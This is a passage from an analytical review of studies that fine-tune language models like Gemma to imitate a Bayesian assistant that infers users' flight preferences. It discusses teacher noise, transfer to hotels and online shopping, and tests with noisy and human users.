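This loss is lowest at q = ¾. The network minimizes it by giving each flight the probability that the user wants it, which is the probability Bayes' rule would give. *Everything Is Prediction* argues more generally that training a network to predict the next word with this kind of loss amounts to estimating Bayesian predictive probabilities. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reaches a similar conclusion from meta-learning, the study of systems that learn how to learn. It argues that a Bayesian predictor adapts faster, on average, than any other predictor to a new task from the mixture of tasks it was built for. Here, each simulated user is one such task.

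With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, oracle teaching should also lead to Bayesian predictions. It should even produce a model that picks the user's favourite flight slightly more often than Bayesian teaching does, because an ideal oracle-tuned model would recommend the flight most likely to be the favourite, while an ideal Bayesian-tuned model would copy the Bayesian assistant's rule of maximising expected reward.

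The advantage of Bayesian teaching must therefore come from limited training, most plausibly because the oracle's labels are noisy. Suppose that, given the record so far, the three flights have probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20% of being the user's favourite. The oracle picks the first flight less than half the time. From its labels alone, it would take roughly 300 examples of this situation to be fairly confident (two standard errors) that the first flight is more popular than the second. The Bayesian assistant normally picks the first flight every time, so a single label is enough. A network doesn't need 300 examples of the same situation, since it can learn from similar ones, but noise still slows it down.

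On this account, each of the Bayesian assistant's recommendations already averages over every user who could have made the earlier choices, whereas an oracle-tuned network has to learn that average from thousands of individual users.

The Bayesian-tuned models seem to learn reasonable levels of uncertainty, even though the training labels don't include any. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared how evenly Gemma and the Bayesian assistant's own rule spread probability over the three flights. The correlation was 0.61 after Bayesian teaching and 0.30 after oracle teaching. A likely reason is that when two flights have almost the same expected reward, a small error in the network's estimate can change which one it picks. The network then can't predict the label reliably, so confident predictions would increase its loss.

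Bayesian-tuned Gemma also makes more sensible mistakes than oracle-tuned Gemma. When it disagrees with the Bayesian assistant, it gives an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for oracle-tuned Gemma.

### Replacing the teacher

Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on the same option sets with other teachers to find out what makes Bayesian teaching work. The results below also include the two standard methods.

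| Who makes the recommendations in training | After round 1 (%) | After round 5 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian assistant, uniform prior | 57 | 76 |
| Bayesian assistant, Gemma's own prior | 51 | 71 |
| Bayesian assistant, the opposite of Gemma's prior | 50 | 66 |
| Oracle | 50 | 61 |
| Oracle with 40% random errors | 40 | 45 |

The last row tests whether wrong labels help in themselves, since errors in training data sometimes stop a network from memorising its examples, and the Bayesian assistant makes many errors. The researchers made the oracle recommend one of the two wrong flights at random 40% of the time. Gemma then did little better than without training, and its results varied a lot between runs. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian assistant's educated mistakes are more useful than random ones.

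The control isn't a perfect match, because the noisy oracle makes errors equally often in every round, whereas the Bayesian assistant makes fewer as it learns. But it supports the noise account in a way that the paper doesn't discuss. If a flight has a probability p of being the user's favourite, the noisy oracle names it with probability

0.6 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.4p

The flight with the highest p still gets the most labels, so with unlimited data, a network would learn to recommend the same flights as under ordinary oracle teaching. But the noise shrinks the differences between the flights' shares of the labels. In the example with probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%, telling the first two flights apart would take about 1,800 labels instead of 300. With the amount of training used, the noise lowered Gemma's final accuracy from 61% to 45%.

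If the noise account is right, models taught by the oracle should improve with more conversations. Qiu and colleagues report no significant improvement from fine-tuning on more examples, but they give no numbers and don't say which teacher they used. If they used the Bayesian assistant, the result is consistent with the noise account, because that teacher's labels contain little noise and its students were already close to its own accuracy. If they used the oracle and a much larger data set, the result would be strong evidence against the noise account. Measuring the accuracy of both teachers' students at, say, 6,000, 25,000 and 100,000 conversations would settle the question and would take some hours of computing.

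The rows with different priors test whether the standard Bayesian assistant's labels are better simply because its uniform prior exactly matches the simulated users. After five rounds, a student trained by a teacher with Gemma's own prior was five points worse than the standard assistant's student, and one trained by a teacher with the opposite prior was ten points worse. Both students still scored far above original Gemma's 37%, so the researchers infer that the correct prior alone doesn't explain the method's success.

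The comparison with oracle teaching, which reached 61%, is more useful for explaining why one teacher beats the other. Bayesian teaching leads by 15 points with the correct prior, by 10 with Gemma's and by 5 with the opposite one. After a single choice, the lead disappears with either wrong prior. A good part of the advantage therefore depends on the teacher knowing how common each kind of user is. With Gemma's prior, the Bayesian assistant itself scored only 52% after one choice and 77% later, and its student scored 51% and 71%. That student therefore copied its teacher about as closely as the standard student did.

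Even the teacher with the opposite prior beats the oracle in the end. Its labels are systematically biased, which more data would not correct, while the oracle's labels are correct for every user. But the biased labels follow consistently from the record, unlike the oracle's. This again suggests that with about 6,000 conversations, consistency matters more than being right about each user.

### Conversations without corrections

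Besides noise, the two sets of conversations differ in the user's feedback. The oracle is never wrong, so in oracle teaching the user always replies that the recommendation is correct, and the model never reads a message like "Your option Flight 1 is incorrect. I prefer Flight 2." It reads many such messages in the test, because it often recommends the wrong flight.

In the oracle's conversations, the assistant always recommends the flight the user chooses, so a network trained on them could learn to infer the user's preferences from its own earlier recommendations and make little use of the user's replies. In the test, it would then use its own mistaken recommendations as evidence of the user's preferences. Bayesian teaching prevents this because the recommendation and the user's choice differ in about 40% of rounds.

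The noisy oracle's conversations contain about as many corrections as the Bayesian assistant's, but Gemma learned little from them, so corrections are evidently not enough by themselves. However, that control added both corrections and noise, so the corrections may have helped while the noise did more harm.

A different teacher could separate the two effects. After each round, it would pick one reward function at random from the posterior and recommend the flight that a user with that function would want. In the eight-user example, it would recommend D three quarters of the time and E one quarter of the time, the same proportions as in the oracle's labels. The labels would therefore be exactly as noisy, but the teacher would often be wrong and the user would correct it. If its students scored about 61%, the lack of corrections would hardly matter. If they scored close to 76%, the lack of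 corrections would be the main reason that oracle teaching does worse. Qiu and colleagues don't report such an experiment. A simpler check would be to test oracle-tuned Gemma on records in which all the earlier recommendations are correct, as in its training.

### Other ways of training on the Bayesian assistant

The researchers also varied the training method, again with Gemma 2 9B and only for Bayesian teaching.

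| Training method | Direct accuracy (%) | Belief-based accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard fine-tuning on recommendations | 76 | 72 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 66 | 70 |
| LoRA | 70 | 68 |
| Training on preference estimates only | 55 | 79 |
| Training on recommendations and preference estimates | 78 | 79 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Here, the better answer was the Bayesian assistant's recommendation and the worse one was a different flight chosen at random. Qiu and colleagues call the result comparable to standard fine-tuning. The belief-based scores are close, but direct accuracy is ten points lower, which is a large drop given that the difference between the Bayesian and oracle teachers is 15 points.

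LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes far fewer computing resources. Its direct accuracy is six points lower than that of full fine-tuning. This loss is probably acceptable for models too large to fine-tune in full, although the researchers didn't apply LoRA to any.

In the last two methods, the model learned to state preferences. After each round, the researchers added the reward function with the highest posterior probability to the conversation as ratings from 1 to 5. Gemma's stated beliefs became almost as useful as the Bayesian assistant's, with a belief-based accuracy of 79%. Gemma's direct accuracy also rose from 37% to 55%, although this training included no recommendations.

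That gain is much larger than the one-point rise in direct accuracy when the researchers wrote the Bayesian assistant's estimates into Gemma's prompt. The difference suggests that the prompt's lists of percentages were part of the reason the earlier gain was so small, and that the original Gemma had some ability to use preferences. Still, the gap between 55% and 79% shows that a model can learn to infer preferences well without learning to apply them equally well. With both kinds of training, Gemma reaches 78%, which is the best direct score of any language model in the study and three points below the Bayesian assistant.

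Under the uniform prior, all the reward functions that remain possible usually tie for the highest probability, so the preference label is one of several equally probable candidates. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose among them. If they chose at random, these labels were noisy too, yet Gemma learned from them very well. That would weaken the case that noise is the main problem with oracle teaching. But the two kinds of training are only loosely comparable, because the preference labels supply four ratings per round instead of one flight number, and belief-based accuracy is a generous measure.

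### Sensitivity to informative choices

A model that has learned to update its beliefs should do better when the user's choices reveal more. The Bayesian assistant does, but original Gemma doesn't, so Qiu and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned versions of Gemma on option sets selected by information gain. The average gain per round ranges from about 0.2 to 1.2. If these figures use natural logarithms, five choices at the low end reduce the 624 reward functions to about 230, and five at the high end leave one or two (624/e⁶ ≈ 1.5).

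Both fine-tuned versions became more accurate as the sets became more informative, then levelled off. Bayesian-tuned Gemma levelled off later and at a higher accuracy than oracle-tuned Gemma, and the difference was clearest on the most informative sets.

The researchers then calculated how much the same choices raised the probability of the true reward function under each model's stated beliefs. For choices that reveal little, this gain rose with the Bayesian assistant's gain, and the two were more closely related after Bayesian teaching than after oracle teaching. For very revealing choices, neither model's gain was related to the Bayesian assistant's. Van Steenkiste and Linzen write that the fine-tuned models learned to give more weight to choices that revealed clearer preferences, but this is accurate only for the less revealing choices.

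One possible reason is that the training conversations used random option sets, so the models rarely saw five very revealing choices in a row. Another is that revealing choices may help mainly by ruling out combinations of preferences, which questions about one feature at a time don't measure. But the second reason doesn't explain why the models' recommendations also stopped improving while the Bayesian assistant's kept improving. Qiu and colleagues conclude that even Bayesian-tuned Gemma only approximates Bayesian reasoning.

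## Whether the skill carries over to other tasks

Qiu and colleagues tested whether models fine-tuned on flight conversations had learned how to learn from a user's choices, or only about flights. Without any further training, the models were given new tasks involving flights with other features, hotels, and real products from an online shop.

### Flights with two to eight features

In the variant closest to the training task, flights have between two and eight features. Four of the possible features did not appear in training: arrival time, length of layover, cancellation policy and number of bags. Every flight with five or more features therefore has at least one that is new to the models. The researchers sampled up to 1,000 simulated users for each number of features.

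More features make the task harder for any assistant. Each new feature multiplies the number of possible reward functions by about five, from 24 with two features to 390,624 with eight, while five choices still allow at most 243 different sequences. With eight features, even perfectly designed option sets would leave about 1,600 reward functions possible, on average, after five choices. The assistant therefore has to judge each flight with more of the weights still uncertain.

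Both kinds of fine-tuning greatly improved the models, and Bayesian teaching again worked considerably better than oracle teaching. The fine-tuned models fell only moderately further behind the Bayesian assistant as the number of features grew. Qiu and colleagues plot these results but don't give exact figures.

The models evidently don't need exactly four features, but how well they handle new ones is less clear. Four of the features in the eight-feature version are familiar, so a model that ignored bags and layovers and judged flights by those four alone would still beat guessing. The paper doesn't give a separate score for option sets in which a new feature determines the choice, which would show how well the models use the new features.

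### Hotels

Hotels have four features: distance to downtown, price, rating and amenities. Flights also have prices, but the other three features are new. Distance and price take 11 values each, and rating and amenities take five each, which makes 3,025 possible hotels. The 624 simulated users have the same kinds of weights as before, so some prefer a one-star hotel far from downtown. Amenities appear as lists, such as "free parking and free breakfast", and the model has to infer that a longer list means a higher value.

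The table gives direct accuracy, with the same models' final accuracy on flights for comparison.

| Assistant | Hotels, after round 1 (%) | Hotels, after round 5 (%) | Flights, after round 5 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, original | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma, oracle-tuned | 46 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma, Bayesian-tuned | 53 | 66 | 76 |
| Llama, original | 38 | 41 | 38 |
| Llama, oracle-tuned | 45 | 56 | 62 |
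| Llama, Bayesian-tuned | 51 | 65 | 75 |
| Qwen, original | 35 | 36 | 37 |
| Qwen, oracle-tuned | 43 | 48 | 53 |
| Qwen, Bayesian-tuned | 50 | 59 | 68 |
| Bayesian assistant | 58 | 81 | 81 |

Every fine-tuned model does better than its original version, and Bayesian teaching works better than oracle teaching in all three model families. All of these differences are statistically significant.

The Bayesian-tuned models lose nine or ten points when they move from flights to hotels, and the oracle-tuned models lose five to eight, but the oracle-tuned models had also gained less on flights. With either teacher, each model's gain over its original version on hotels is about 60% to 75% of its gain on flights. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to produce better hotel recommendations because the models learn more from it, and there is no sign that a larger share of what they learn carries over.

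Most of the loss on hotels appears when a model has to combine several choices. After one choice, Bayesian-tuned Gemma is one point behind the Bayesian assistant on flights and five points behind on hotels. After five choices, it is five points behind on flights and 15 points behind on hotels.

### Products from an online shop

The shopping task is much further from the training data. It uses WebShop, a simulated online shop that other researchers built from real product listings. Qiu and colleagues took the 100 categories with the most products and sampled ten users for each. These users have goals instead of weights. For example, one user shopping for a bed wants a wood frame, easy assembly and twin size. Each product has a title and a description of up to 800 characters. A text-matching program scores the products against the user's goals, and the user prefers the one with the highest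 score.

The researchers had no Bayesian assistant for the shopping task, so for comparison they fine-tuned the same three models directly on shopping conversations. These conversations presumably contained the users' true choices, which would make this a form of oracle teaching.

| Model | After round 1 (%) | After round 5 (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, original | 46 | 54 | 8 |
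| Gemma, oracle-tuned on flights | 50 | 61 | 11 |
| Gemma, Bayesian-tuned on flights | 59 | 73 | 14 |
| Gemma, trained on shopping | 76 | 84 | 8 |
| Llama, original | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Llama, oracle-tuned on flights | 49 | 63 | 14 |
| Llama, Bayesian-tuned on flights | 57 | 70 | 13 |
| Llama, trained on shopping | 73 | 82 | 9 |
| Qwen, original | 42 | 43 | 1 |
| Qwen, oracle-tuned on flights | 57 | 66 | 9 |
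| Qwen, Bayesian-tuned on flights | 59 | 69 | 10 |
| Qwen, trained on shopping | 72 | 81 | 9 |

For Gemma, Bayesian teaching on flights closes 63% of the gap between the original model and the version trained on shopping. It closes 48% of the gap for Llama and 68% for Qwen. This is the most impressive transfer result in the study, because the training conversations gave only four facts about each made-up flight, and the models then had to read advertising copy about beds and shoes.

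The choice of teacher matters less on shopping than on flights. The Bayesian-tuned model scores 12 points higher than the oracle-tuned one for Gemma and seven points higher for Llama, but only three points higher for Qwen, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.28). Oracle-tuned Llama is not significantly better than original Llama (p = 0.20). Oracle teaching on flights improved Qwen more on shopping (23 points) than on flights (16 points), so any practice with this kind of conversation would probably fix some of original Qwen's problems with shopping.

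A score above 50% is weaker evidence of learning on the shopping task than on flights, because the shoppers don't come in pairs with opposite preferences. For example, a shopper may want a machine-washable shirt, but no shopper is looking for one that can't be machine washed. An assistant could therefore do fairly well by favouring products with many popular attributes, without learning anything about the individual.

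Improvement over the rounds is better evidence. Even the original Gemma and Llama improve by eight and nine points on shopping, although they gain nothing or almost nothing on flights. Shopping goals may be easier to pick up because they are expressed in words. If the user's first choice is machine washable, the model can look for the same phrase in the next three products.

Much of the lead of the models trained on shopping comes from what they learned before the first round. They are 13 to 17 points ahead of the Bayesian-tuned models after one choice and 11 or 12 points ahead after five. A model can't learn from flight conversations what shoppers usually want or how WebShop's scoring program works. The Bayesian-tuned models improve at least as much from round to round, though from a lower starting point.

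### How much the tasks have in common

Van Steenkiste and Linzen describe the newly acquired skills as "not task-specific" and write that language models can become "adaptive agents capable of cross-domain reasoning". But the conversation changes little between flights, hotels and shopping, apart from its subject. In all three, the user opens with almost the same words and says that its preferences will remain the same. In each of five rounds, it then offers a short list of options and reveals the right answer after the model's recommendation.

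A model could do well at conversations of this kind without anything resembling Bayes' rule. Suppose that it simply favours options that resemble the user's earlier picks and differ from the options the user passed over. For options described by numbers, it could estimate the weights as

θ̂ = Σ (features of the chosen option − average features of the other two)

where the sum runs over the rounds so far. In the eight-user example, a user who picks A (0.2, 0.7) passes over B and C, whose average is (0.65, 0.4). The estimate is (−0.45, 0.3), which gives D a score of 0.135, E −0.15 and F −0.255. The rule recommends D, just as the Bayesian assistant does. Across all eight users, it is right in round 2 for five, compared with six for the Bayesian assistant. The difference comes from the user who picks C, for whom the similarity rule recommends the wrong flight.

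This rule needs no probabilities, and it would transfer easily. It works for hotels as it stands, and a version for shopping could count the words that a product shares with earlier picks. Qiu and colleagues don't report how such a rule scores on any of their tasks, though the scores would be easy to calculate. Without them, it is hard to say how much of the transfer requires probabilistic reasoning. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026), which proposes a different way of building priors, also interprets the study narrowly, treating success in imitating a Bayesian assistant as evidence only about the behaviour that the researchers tested.

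### When the structure of the task changes

A newer study found no transfer at all between tasks that differ more deeply. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to copy a Bayesian program that also chooses its own questions. At each turn, the program asks the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. The researchers used three puzzles:

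- **Films.** A simulated user has hidden weights on eight film attributes. The assistant asks the user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommends one of 40 others.
- **Circuits.** Three hidden logic circuits each take three inputs. The assistant tests 18 of the 24 combinations of circuit and input, then has to state all 24 outputs.
- **Words.** The assistant guesses a secret word from a list of 40 and gets feedback on each letter.

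Some students learned only the teacher's actions, meaning its questions and final answers. Others also learned to write out its beliefs before acting.

| Measure | Llama before training | Copies actions | Copies actions and beliefs | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends the user's best film (%) | 3.2 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 |
| States all circuit outputs correctly (%) | 0 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 100 |
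| Average guesses to find the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Bayesian teaching also works on tasks other than flight booking if the model is trained on those tasks. But for film recommendation, the task most like flight booking, training a student only to copy its teacher's actions was not enough. When Li and colleagues gave this student its teacher's questions, its recommendations hardly improved. When a program chose the film from the student's own questions and answers, the success rate rose to much nearer the teacher's. The student had therefore gathered useful evidence but couldn't turn it into a good recommendation. Gemma had the same difficulty with flights before fine-tuning, and learning to copy recommendations removed most of it. The difference may be partly because each film conversation contains one recommendation, chosen from 40 options, whereas each flight conversation contains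 five, each chosen from three.

A more exact Bayesian teacher didn't always produce a better student. On films, replacing the teacher's approximate beliefs with nearly exact ones raised the success rate from 34.5% to 40.9%. On circuits, exact beliefs lowered the action-only student's success rate from 92.0% to 64.3%. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't shown, that the exact teacher's way of choosing between equally good questions made its behaviour harder to predict. This would fit the idea that Bayesian teaching beats oracle teaching on flights because its labels are more consistent.

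Li and colleagues tested transfer by training student models on two of the three puzzles and testing them on the third, for each combination. Each student solved the two puzzles it had trained on. On the third, the students did about as well as Llama before training, except in one combination, where training made performance worse. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learns a procedure specific to each task, and they contrast this with the transfer that Qiu and colleagues report.

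The two findings are compatible. Flights, hotels and shop products have different content, but an assistant can handle all three by working out what the chosen options have in common. That method doesn't help with a hidden circuit. The comparison is loose, however, because Li and colleagues also had their students choose questions, used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and trained only one model per condition. A cleaner test would be to try the existing flight-tuned models on coin flips or the game with four buttons. If they had learned to update probabilities in general, they should beat their original versions there too.

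### Conditions still to be tested

The simulated users' preferences never change. A real traveller may start to care about departure times after having a child, and an assistant would then have to discount some of the traveller's earlier choices. The Bayesian assistant can't do this, so the language models trained to imitate it have had no examples to learn from.

No one has shown that the skill survives longer conversations, either. Qiu and colleagues tested 30 rounds only with the original Gemma. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) suggests caution, though it concerns a different kind of network. It re-examines a network that had seemed to match a Bayesian model at learning artificial languages. The original evaluation counted only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. In one language, every string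 has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The network had learned this pattern only up to a certain length, and on longer strings it predicted the end too early.

Users in these tests also give feedback in a fixed form, whereas people in ordinary conversation explain themselves, hint and change the subject. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) trained models to infer preferences from ordinary dialogue and found supervised fine-tuning relatively weak. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it copy them, improved the average score by 22%. The paper's explanation is that users often don't state their preferences directly and some turns reveal nothing new. The human messages from FlightPref would be a good test for the Bayesian-tuned models. An open-ended request, such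 as planning a weekend away, would be harder because the assistant would have to think of the options itself.

Medicine is another possible application. *BALAR* (2026) describes training a model on patient cases to copy a Bayesian program's running record of its beliefs and the next question it asks. A second stage uses direct preference optimisation to favour the most informative question over the least informative one. Because the model is trained on patient cases, this doesn't test whether a skill learned on flights would carry over to medicine.

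Qiu and colleagues also leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help larger models or models that reason in words. Larger models remain untested, because the later studies by Tsvilodub and colleagues and by Li and colleagues use models similar in size to those Qiu and colleagues used.

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it used to do well. Qiu and colleagues report no tests of other abilities, such as arithmetic or writing, after fine-tuning. The adjustments were few and small, so any loss may be slight. Studies of this problem, such as *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), test general abilities alongside the trained ones. The same check would be easy to run on the Bayesian-tuned models.

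## When users do not choose as the assistant assumes

The users in the flight, hotel and shopping tests are programs that always pick the option with the highest score. Real people misread fares, change their minds and care about things that the four features leave out. The Bayesian assistant can't allow for any of this, because its all-or-nothing likelihood permanently rules out any reward function that conflicts with even one of the user's choices.

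### What one careless choice does

In the eight-user example, the user picked A and then E, which left only the weights (−1, −1), those of someone who wants short, cheap flights. Suppose round 3 offers K (0.2, 0.3), L (0.6, 0.1) and M (0.9, 0.8), written as (duration, price). This user's favourite is K, with a reward of −0.5, against −0.7 for L and −1.7 for M. But the user is in a hurry, notices only the low fare and picks L.

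The likelihood of picking L under (−1, −1) is 0, and the other seven reward functions already have a probability of 0. Bayes' rule then divides 0 by 0, so the posterior is undefined. Qiu and colleagues don't cover this case in their description of the update rule. The program might go back to its prior, keep its last posterior or guess, and its accuracy with inconsistent users depends on which it does.

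A slip in round 1 can mislead the assistant without causing an error straight away. If the same user carelessly picks B and then correctly picks E, the only reward function that fits both choices is (0, −1), which describes someone who wants cheap flights and doesn't care how long they take. The assistant now gives that wrong reward function a probability of 1. When the user picks K in round 3, as someone who wants short, cheap flights should, no reward function fits all three choices.

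Such failures can be common. If a user chooses wrongly in 10% of rounds, independently each time, the true reward function remains a candidate after all five choices in only 59% of conversations (0.9⁵). If the user chooses wrongly in 40% of rounds, that falls to 8%.

### A likelihood that allows for mistakes

Suppose that the assistant instead expects the user to pick the favourite 90% of the time and each of the other two flights 5% of the time. After the choices of A and E, the probability of (−1, −1) is

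0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 0.81

Four of the other reward functions fit one of the two choices, and three fit neither. The table continues the calculation through the slip in round 3 and a fourth round. In the fourth round, the user chooses among N (0.1, 0.4), P (0.7, 0.2) and Q (0.5, 0.9) and picks the favourite, N. The numbers come from an independent calculation, not from Qiu and colleagues.

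| Weights (duration, price) | After A and E (%) | After the slip to L (%) | After N (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−1, −1) | 81.2 | 44.9 | 89.2 |
| (0, −1) | 4.5 | 44.9 | 5.0 |
| (−1, 0) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| (−1, 1) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| (1, −1) | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |

After the slip, two explanations fit the choices equally well. Either the user wants short, cheap flights and slipped in round 3, or the user cares only about price and slipped in round 1. The mean weights are −0.47 on duration and −0.87 on price, so the assistant correctly recommends N in round 4. The user's choice of N then makes (−1, −1) clearly the most likely weights again. Because the assistant allows for slips, it learns more slowly from users who never slip, and two perfect choices leave it 81% sure instead of certain.

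A fixed 5% treats all mistakes alike, although people probably confuse two similar flights more often than a good one and a terrible one. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, give the standard rule that psychologists use for this, based on work by Luce from 1959. Each option's probability grows exponentially with its reward:

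P(o | θ, O) = exp(β r(o; θ)) / Σ exp(β r(o′; θ))

where the sum runs over all the options in the set. Liu and colleagues' version has no β, which is a common addition that sets how reliably people pick what they like best. With β = 10, a user with weights (−1, −1) picks K 88% of the time, L 12% of the time and M less than once in 100,000 choices. The rule also makes the size of the weights matter. A user with weights (−0.5, −0.5) would pick K only 73% of the time, so with enough choices, the assistant could tell mild preferences from strong ones. Under the all-or-nothing likelihood it never can.

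### Five hundred people as users

To test the models on real people's choices, Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific to act as users. Each participant first rated their preferences for the four flight features on the usual five-point scale, then picked a flight from each of five option sets. The researchers made 50 lists of five sets and gave each list to ten people. They told participants to choose in line with their ratings and made them wait at least 30 seconds before each choice. The median participant finished in just over five minutes.

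The March 2025 version of the study had only 30 such conversations. People's choices matched their ratings 90% of the time in the first round but 70% in the last, and accuracy dropped in the last round even for the Bayesian assistant. For the larger study, the researchers therefore added three reshuffled copies of every conversation, so that no option set always came last. This produced 2,000 conversations, but the choices in them still came from only 500 people.

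The choices matched the ratings 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picking. People would reach 60% if, for example, they followed their ratings in 40% of rounds and picked at random in the rest (0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6). That much carelessness would be surprising in people who had been told to be consistent and made to wait, so carelessness is probably only part of the explanation.

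The ratings are a crude measure of what people want. Someone who rates both low fares and short flights as strong preferences gets a weight of −1 on each. Since prices span about $900 and durations about 19.5 hours, equal weights imply that an hour is worth about $46. These weights therefore favour an eight-hour flight for $190 over a two-and-a-half-hour flight for $550. Many travellers would pay the extra $360 to save five and a half hours, and the study would count them as inconsistent. People may also have hard limits, such as never changing planes, which a weighted sum of features cannot express.

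Qiu and colleagues tested the models in two ways. In the first test, the right answer is the flight the person actually picked. Because people's choices often don't match their own ratings, a program that knew those ratings exactly would be right only 60% of the time. In the second test, the models see the person's real choices and then recommend flights from 100 new option sets, where the right answer is the flight the person's ratings imply. The right answers are then consistent with the ratings, although the choices the models learn from still often aren't. This test also assumes that people's ratings are a better guide to what they want than their choices are, which is doubtful.

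On the new option sets, Bayesian-tuned Gemma did best overall, ahead of original Gemma, oracle-tuned Gemma and the Bayesian assistant. Original Gemma was the most accurate of the four before seeing any choices, but became less accurate over the rounds. The researchers plot accuracy by round but don't give exact figures.

People whose choices matched their ratings in at least four of the five rounds make up 40.4% of the data. If everyone were equally consistent and mismatches were independent, a 60% match rate would put about 34% of people in this group, so some people seem to be more consistent than others. All the models did better with this group, and Bayesian-tuned Gemma's lead over original Gemma grew. But these people behave most like the simulated users, so a model trained on simulated users should be expected to do better with them. Many of them still chose against their ratings once,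 which is enough to make the Bayesian assistant rule out the reward function they stated.

### Good recommendations without learning

Original Gemma does surprisingly well with people given its 37% accuracy on the standard flight task, mainly because people want similar things. Some combinations of preferences were far more common than others among the participants. Hardly any real traveller wants a long, expensive flight, so the 50% limit on fixed rules doesn't apply here. The assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option, which van Steenkiste and Linzen criticise, is often correct for these participants.

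Qiu and colleagues' test on simulated users with the participants' stated preferences supports this explanation. Those users are perfectly consistent, so they never choose carelessly, but original Gemma still reached about 60%. The paper's main text describes this as a result for consistent human users, but according to the appendix, the users are programs with human preferences.

Original Gemma's accuracy fell over the rounds, which means that the users' choices made its recommendations worse. A model that ignored those choices would have kept its good initial accuracy. Bayesian-tuned Gemma's problem was its start, which was less accurate than original Gemma's. It had learned from 624 users who were as likely to want expensive flights as cheap ones, so fine-tuning apparently removed some useful knowledge about real travellers.

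Neither of the two tests includes a program that assigns every user the participants' average weights and never updates them. Such a program would be a helpful comparison. If it matched Bayesian-tuned Gemma after five rounds, learning from each user's choices would have given Gemma no advantage over knowing the average traveller's preferences.

### Simulated users who make mistakes

With people, it is hard to tell whether they chose carelessly or their preferences were measured badly. Qiu and colleagues therefore also tested simulated users who picked a flight other than their favourite with a fixed probability. They varied this probability from 0% to 100% and measured the accuracy of the three versions of Gemma and the Bayesian assistant after five rounds.

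All four became less accurate as the noise increased. The Bayesian assistant was the most accurate without noise, but Bayesian-tuned Gemma was the most accurate between 10% and 60% noise. The researchers call this range realistic, and it includes the 40% rate at which people's choices departed from their ratings.

The highest noise levels are extreme, though. At 60% noise, the user picks the favourite 40% of the time and each of the other two flights 30% of the time, so the assistant can learn very little from a choice. At 67%, the user picks all three equally often, and the assistant can learn nothing. The comparison between 10% and 40% is the most relevant to an assistant for actual travellers. Even at 10% noise, the Bayesian assistant rules out the true reward function in about four conversations out of ten.

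### Whether the student really beats its teacher

Qiu and colleagues present the results with noisy and human users as an advantage of language models trained to imitate a symbolic program (one that works by explicit rules, like the Bayesian assistant) over the program itself. This is a fair description of the scores, but it is much weaker as a claim about language models and Bayesian inference, because the program was using a wrong model of its users.

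The right model for the noisy simulated users is easy to write down. If the noise is 20%, the likelihood is 0.8 for the favourite and 0.1 for each of the other flights. Apart from ties, no system could form better beliefs about the user from the same choices than an assistant with this likelihood. Neither the noise experiment nor the human study includes such an assistant, so the results show only that Gemma copes with mistakes better than a program that assumes mistakes never happen. Even a rule that uses no probabilities might do better than that program. The similarity rule from the discussion of transfer, which favours options resembling the user's earlier picks, gives weights of −0.6 on duration and −0.75 on price after the choices of A, E and L. It recommends N in round 4, as does the noise-tolerant assistant.

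Gemma's tolerance may have a similar source, though this is only a guess about the mechanism. Its training conversations contained no mistakes by users, so it had no examples of how to discount one. But a network normally reaches an answer by adding up many small influences from the evidence, so one odd choice shifts the answer without overriding the rest of the evidence.

With people, the assistant's prior was wrong as well as its likelihood. It assumed that expensive flights are as popular as cheap ones, and the prior matters more when each choice provides less evidence. Suppose the assistant in the eight-user example expects people to pick their favourite 60% of the time and each other flight 20% of the time. After choices A and E, the probability of (−1, −1) is 38%, compared with 81% when it expected them to pick their favourite 90% of the time. If it also knew that 40% of travellers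 want short, cheap flights, with the other seven types equally common, the probability would be 74%.

The missing comparison would be easy to run because Qiu and colleagues have published their data. Someone could estimate a prior and a noise level from 400 of the participants, give both to the Bayesian assistant and test it on the other 100. Alternatively, the assistant could treat the noise level as another unknown. If it tracked, say, five possible noise levels for each reward function, it would have 3,120 combinations to consider instead of 624.

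The improved program might not do better than Gemma with real people. Gemma's original training included a lot of text about travel, and it may have retained information about what people want that four weights can't capture, such as a dislike of arriving in the middle of the night. If Gemma still did better, that would be real evidence for the researchers' claim. If it did worse, a sensible next step would be to train it to imitate the improved program, using simulated users who have realistic tastes and sometimes make mistakes. Qiu and colleagues did train Gemma on assistants with other priors, but all their simulated users in training always chose the option they preferred most.

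Even without this test, their position has some merit, because Gemma handled users' mistakes without being given an error rate. That tolerance is useful for a task like web shopping, where the likelihood is hard to write down.

### How rational models expect people to be

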